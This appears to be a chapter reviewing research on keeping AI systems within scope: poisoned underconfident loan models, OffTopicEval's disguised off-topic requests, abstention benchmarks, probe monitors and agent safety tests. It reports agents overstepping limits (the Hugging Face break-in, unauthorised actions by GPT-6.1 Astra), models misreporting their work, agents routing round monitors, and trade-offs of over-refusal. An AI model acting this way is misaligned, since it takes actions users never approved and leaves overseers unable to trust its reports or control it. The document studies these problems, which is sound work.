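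To show that the lender's trick is practical, they built an attack called Mirage. It trains a model normally on most people but lowers its confidence on a chosen group. For that group, the training target gives the correct one of $C$ labels a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{C}$$

and each of the others $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct label gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still gives the right answer, but a lender that requires 90% confidence will never act on it.

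In one test, the model predicted whether people would repay a loan. The attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted home improvement loans, about 2% of the data. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, and its accuracy on the target group stayed at about 94%, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the attack.

The attack leaves evidence because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. Confidential Guardian checks for this on a set of reference cases. It groups the model's predictions into confidence bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. Suppose the band around 60% contains 200 people from the target group, for whom the model is right 94% of the time, and 300 people whose outcomes are hard to predict, for whom it is right 60% of the time. Across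 the band, the model is right about 73.6% of the time, a gap of 13.6 points from its confidence. In the loan test, the gap in the affected band was 11.4 points.

The lender may refuse to reveal its model and could report false confidence scores. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits to a model, then proves that this model produced the scores and that no band's gap exceeds a published limit.

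For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, the estimated time was 333 seconds per case, so 10,000 cases would take more than five weeks unless the auditor divided the work among several machines.

The check works only if the reference cases include enough of the people the lender has targeted. In the experiments, detection became less reliable as the researchers removed members of the target group. Models can become miscalibrated by accident, so a failed check does not prove dishonesty and should lead to further investigation.

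Passing the check does not prove that the lender is treating people fairly either. A lender could collect so little information about young applicants that its model is 60% confident about them and right 60% of the time. The model's confidence would match its accuracy, but the lender could still send nearly all of these applicants to the long review.

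## Language models and agents outside their assigned purpose

A loan model can only score loans, but a large language model will attempt almost any request. A bank's customer assistant built on one can explain organic chemistry or draft a will, although the bank meant it only to answer questions about accounts.

Comparing a request with a model's training data is a poor way to tell whether the request is in scope. A general model has trained on text about most subjects, so a chemistry question looks familiar even when the model is deployed as a bank's assistant. A question about the bank's new fee schedule may look less familiar, because the bank wrote the schedule after the model's training ended. A novelty detector could therefore flag the fee question, which is in scope, and pass the chemistry question, which is not.

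The bank sets the scope in other ways, by writing a *system prompt* (text at the start of every conversation that describes the assistant's job and limits) and by deciding which tools the assistant may use. The plant app received no information about why somebody was photographing a berry, but the assistant's input describes its intended scope. When the assistant goes outside that scope, it has often failed to use context it was given.

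Such an assistant can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. It can answer a request outside its purpose, such as the chemistry question. It can answer a question that has no definite answer, such as "How much will my transfer cost?" from a customer who hasn't given the amount. Or it can do more than the customer authorised, such as closing a savings account to clear an overdraft when the customer only wanted to ask about a fee.

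### Intent classifiers

Older chatbots were built to serve a fixed list of purposes. An *intent classifier* matched each message to one of them, such as "check balance", and a separate routine handled each purpose. CLINC150, a dataset that Larson and colleagues published in 2019, has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope messages that match none of them. Engineers could train the classifier with a 151st class for out-of-scope messages, or have it reject messages when its confidence was low. Larson and colleagues found that classifiers that did well on the 150 intents struggled to recognise out-of-scope messages.

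Failing to detect an out-of-scope message did limited damage, though. A banking bot that mistook a chemistry question for one about exchange rates would quote an exchange rate because it had no routine for chemistry, whereas a language model would answer the chemistry question.

### Disguised requests

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models keep to an assigned purpose. It used system prompts written for 21 assistants, including a banking helper, a human-resources helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it may and must not do, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and how to decline, with examples.

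They had ChatGPT-5 write 50 legitimate questions for each assistant and kept only those that three people all judged to be within its purpose. They took the off-topic questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, using 3,351 of its factual multiple-choice questions. A language model then rewrote each question for every assistant so that it sounded like part of the assistant's job but still asked for the same thing. For example, a bank customer might claim to need the boiling point of ethanol to complete an insurance form. A second model judged that more than 98% of the disguised questions kept their original content.

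The table gives results in English for some of the models. The numbers in brackets are parameters, in billions.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
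| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The last four are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across the twelve open-weight models in the main comparison, the average refusal rate was about 70% for plain off-topic questions and 26% for disguised ones. A rate of 50% isn't a natural baseline here, although Lei and colleagues describe lower rates as worse than chance. A model that answers everything would refuse 0%, which would show only that it never declines.

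They also combine the acceptance rate $A$ and the average refusal rate $R$ into one score, $2AR/(A+R)$. Mistral and Qwen-3 (235) have similar scores, 80.0 and 77.8, but Mistral refuses 27% of legitimate questions and Qwen-3 only 1%, a large difference that a bank's customers would notice.

Neither model size nor step-by-step reasoning had a consistent effect on refusal rates. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model refused 46% of disguised questions and the 32-billion-parameter one refused 17%. With reasoning, the 32-billion model's rate fell to 4%, while a 30-billion model's rose from 24% to 93%.

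Answering one off-topic question can make a model more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues set up Llama-3.3 as a human-resources assistant, gave it a disguised off-topic question that it was known to answer, and then sent another off-topic question. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53% for plain questions and from 69% to 3% for disguised ones. The four other models in this test also refused far fewer disguised questions after already answering one.

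The starting figure of 69% is surprising because Llama-3.3 refused only 4% of disguised questions on average across the 21 assistants. The refusal rate must depend heavily on the assigned purpose or on how the prompt describes it, so an operator can't rely on a model's average.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the closed models in the table, so these rates don't describe current products. Even in 2025, a high score didn't guarantee that a model would stay within its assigned purpose. Lei and colleagues report that they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer coding questions in off-topic conversations by disguising the request further, though they withhold the details.

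### Reminders and their cost

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each a short instruction added after the user's message. The *reminder* tells the model to forget the text above it, focus on the system prompt and then respond. The *rewrite* tells the model to reduce the user's message to its simplest form and respond to that, which should remove any disguise.

In the table, the first figure is the share of legitimate questions accepted and the second is the share of disguised questions refused.

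| Model | No remedy | Rewrite | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 99.6%, 4% | 91%, 37% | 98%, 85% |
| Qwen-3 (30) | 85%, 24% | 89%, 73% | 86%, 97% |
| Phi-4 (15) | 95%, 28% | 91%, 75% | 84%, 80% |
| Gemma-3 (27) | 74%, 18% | 93%, 19% | 37%, 69% |

The reminder worked very well for Llama-3.3 and Qwen-3, with almost no downside, but it made Gemma-3 refuse nearly two-thirds of legitimate questions. The effect also varied by language. The reminder slightly raised Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions in English but lowered it from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

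Wrongly refusing legitimate requests matters more when off-topic ones are rare. One of the remedies raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for disguised questions from 37% to 94%, but lowered its acceptance rate for legitimate ones from 97% to 57%. (The results table lists these figures under the reminder, while the paper's text swaps the two remedies for closed models.) Suppose a bank receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are disguised off-topic questions. The remedy would stop about 11 more of those and turn away about 393 more customers with legitimate questions. Few banks would accept that to avoid answering some chemistry questions, though they might if the forbidden requests were for other customers' data.

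### Filters and narrower training

A bank could instead put a separate filter in front of the assistant, such as a small intent classifier or a second language model, to check each message against the scope. The bank can test and update the filter without changing the assistant. If the filter examines each message on its own, an earlier lapse can't influence it, but it also can't interpret messages that depend on earlier ones, such as "What about the second one?"

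Using both layers stops more off-topic requests but also refuses more legitimate ones. Suppose a filter stops 90% of disguised questions and 5% of legitimate ones. If the bank put it in front of Qwen-3 (235), the share of disguised questions that got an answer would fall from 71% to about 7%, and the share of legitimate questions refused would rise from 1% to about 6%. The 7% is optimistic because it assumes that the filter and the model make independent mistakes, when a disguise that gets past one will often get past the other.

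Developers can also train the model for a narrower job. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for finding security flaws in systems that researchers have permission to test. OpenAI trained it to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised. The company's safety test for the model draws on a July 2026 incident in which agents in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task.

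The researcher still has to supply the list of targets, so this kind of training teaches a model to follow a scope that somebody else sets. Training a fixed scope into a model is less flexible. If a bank's model was trained to discuss only current accounts, it might refuse questions about mortgages after the bank began to sell mortgages, until somebody retrained it.

A model can be trained to refuse disguised questions without refusing many legitimate ones. GPT-4o mini refused 93% of disguised questions but also 35% of legitimate ones, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of disguised questions and only 0.2% of legitimate ones. The benchmark results don't show which part of the training made the difference.

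Lei and colleagues also tested *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it runs. They compared the activations under an assistant's normal system prompt with those under a prompt that reversed its rules, and used the difference to push the model towards the normal rules. For the medical scheduler built on Phi-4, this raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 57% to 73% without affecting legitimate ones. For a banking helper built on a small Mistral model, it raised the rate only from 0% to 6%. The method also requires searching for the best layer and strength for each model and task.

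### Questions without an answer

A question can be within scope and still have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much Prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A vet's assistant should handle this request, but it can't name a dose without the dog's weight.

The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out necessary facts or are unclear about what the user wants.

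Kirichenko and colleagues produced more questions with missing facts by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, "A baker makes 12 loaves an hour for five hours. How many loaves does she make?" would become "How many loaves does she make?" A model could abstain by saying it didn't know, explaining what was wrong with the question or answering only part of it. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

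The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. This share ranged from almost all in one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average across the datasets. More accurate models abstained more often on maths problems with missing facts, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

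Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less on maths and science questions, which this training focuses on. One of them, s1.1, became more accurate when it had more room to reason before answering, but its abstention rate stayed the same on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

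The probable cause is that much of the training gives a point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. In terms of Chow's rule, abstaining has the same penalty as a wrong answer, so the best policy is never to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example responses, and then on data about which responses were preferred, increased abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it. Abstention on questions with missing facts fell sharply in the first stage, perhaps because few of the examples had facts missing. A developer who trains a model to stay within a scope should expect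 a similar drop in abstention on any kind of request that the examples leave out.

A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many unnecessary abstentions. The comparison included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from two modified open-weight models, and varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. Developers may also have changed what they reward since then, so current reasoning models may not have the same weakness to the same degree.

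### Signs of recognition before a wrong answer

Reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models maths problems made unanswerable, for example by leaving out a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem didn't contain enough information.

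The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. In the other cases, some invented the missing facts, and others kept reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information. When Liu, Liu and colleagues interrupted these long attempts and asked for an immediate answer, more than half could produce a correct "I don't know".

Liu, Liu and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem is answerable. By the end of the models' reasoning, most probes were more than 80% accurate. The researchers conclude that the models detect the flaw in a problem but don't act on it.

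The probe supports the narrower claim that the activations contain information separating the two groups of problems. Some of that information may come from odd wording that the changes left in the problems, or from doubts already present in the written reasoning. The interruptions are better evidence because in those cases the model itself produced the right response.

The probe's signal can be useful whatever its source. Liu, Liu and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the probe's output while the model reasons and encourages the model to abstain when the problem appears unanswerable. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by one to two points in both. An existing method that ends the reasoning early raised the weakest model's abstention only to 36% and lowered its accuracy by almost seven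 points.

The monitor needs access to a model's activations, so a bank that rents a model through an online service could not install one itself. It also works only if the activations reflect the problem. If a customer leaves out a fact without realizing it is relevant, and the model has not learned that it is relevant either, a probe may have nothing to detect.

### Quitting a task

An agent with tools can act on a wrong guess. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to grant delivery access to someone called Alice Smith. If the information is ambiguous and the agent proceeds anyway, it may let the wrong person in.

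They used ToolEmu to study whether agents would stop in such situations. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the results of the agent's actions, so no real accounts or homes are at risk. Its 144 scenarios cover 36 sets of tools, including ones for banking, medical records and home security. The user's instruction is always well-meant but leaves out something important, and the simulator is designed to make a mistake likely.

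Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models with three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. A simple version told the agent it could quit at any time. A detailed version required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm, needed more information to act safely, or didn't know enough to judge the consequences. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table compares the baseline with the detailed version.

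| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit, detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 (8) | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

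Across all 12 models, the detailed version, which told agents when to quit, raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple version, which only allowed them to quit, raised safety by 0.17. Most of the detailed version's safety gain came from the six proprietary models, which improved by 0.64 on average, compared with about 0.15 for the open-weight models. The proprietary models also lost more helpfulness, about 0.10 points.

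An agent can be safe without quitting often. With the detailed instruction, GPT-5 was nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet, although it quit a sixth as often and was almost twice as helpful. It may have found a safe way to finish the task more often.

The loss of helpfulness was small in the experiment but may be larger in ordinary work. Every scenario contained a hidden risk, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an agent would abandon a harmless task. An agent that followed the detailed instruction literally might quit most tasks, because it can rarely rule out every negative consequence. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

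The scenarios tested incomplete instructions rather than explicit limits on what the agent could do. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of violation. Its 356 tasks use a working file system, web browser and command line inside a sealed environment. In some tasks the user is malicious, in others a simulated colleague tries to mislead the agent, and in others the request is harmless but has an easy, unsafe solution.

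When agents reached the risky point in a task, a language model judged their behaviour unsafe in 49% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4, 53% for GPT-5 and up to 73% for o3-mini. These figures include attempts at unsafe actions that failed. A program that checked only for actual damage found it in 32% of o3-mini's cases. Agents failed 35–49% of tasks before reaching the risky point, usually because they couldn't navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. A more capable agent would reach that point more often, so it could take more unsafe actions in total even if its rate of unsafe behaviour there stayed the same.

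### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to complete difficult tasks with less human help and had planned to launch in October. Problems with authorised scope contributed to the decision. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, gives two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

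CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two problems with the model. One was deception, since the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

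Acting without permission and failing to report it make each other worse. If a bank's assistant closes a savings account without permission and reports it, the customer can complain the same day. If the assistant leaves the closure out of its report, the customer may not find out until a payment fails.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor, which may be part of the reason it overstepped. Training that discourages an agent from stopping at obstacles could also encourage workarounds that nobody approved. This is a plausible guess, since the reports don't establish what caused the regression.

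In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later cited the model as one it had held back to meet its safety standards. It then released a successor, and on 17 November published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the new models. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, so users still have reason to check an agent's account of what it did.

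### Instructions, training or permissions

Instructions are the most direct way to define scope, because only the operator and the user know what they want done. They are easy to change and can be as specific as the task requires. But a model may understand an instruction and still not follow it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated security exercises in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its standard safeguards. The model sometimes went beyond the stated scope, even after reasoning that an action was outside it. The institute cautions that signs that the exercises were simulated may have influenced this behaviour.

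External permissions apply regardless of what the model does. The bank's payment system can reject any transfer above £100 that the customer hasn't confirmed, however the assistant interpreted the request. But harm can build up over many actions that are each within the limit. Ten transfers of £90 would move £900 unless there were also a daily limit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw agents take steps that were safe individually but unsafe together.

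*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing limits for agents. One study tested agents that carried out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because agents found other unsafe routes.

Such a high blocking rate can achieve so little partly because an agent can keep trying. If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 71% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agent gives up after the first block, it stays safe but leaves the task unfinished. A monitor therefore works better if the agent is trained or instructed to ask for help when blocked.

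Someone also has to turn the intended limits into rules a program can check. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25–34% of the translations had the right meaning. A monitor that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. The evidence in this field is thin, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low.

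Permissions can also fail technically. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without live internet access and to isolate them behind several barriers. It also concluded that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors them in most settings. OpenAI says isolation and monitoring matter most during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

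It is probably best for instructions to define the scope, training to make models follow it and ask when it is unclear, and permissions to limit the damage when models fail to do so. Permissions deserve most of the effort when an action is irreversible and easy to describe, such as making a payment or deleting a file. They are much less useful for the chemistry question, because answering it requires no tool that the bank could withhold.

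None of this covers a limit that nobody thought to state. A customer may let the assistant move money between her accounts without mentioning that one holds her late mother's estate, which she isn't allowed to spend. A transfer out of that account would be within the assistant's permissions and instructions. The assistant could avoid the mistake only by asking about the account first, and it would need a reason to ask, such as the account's name.
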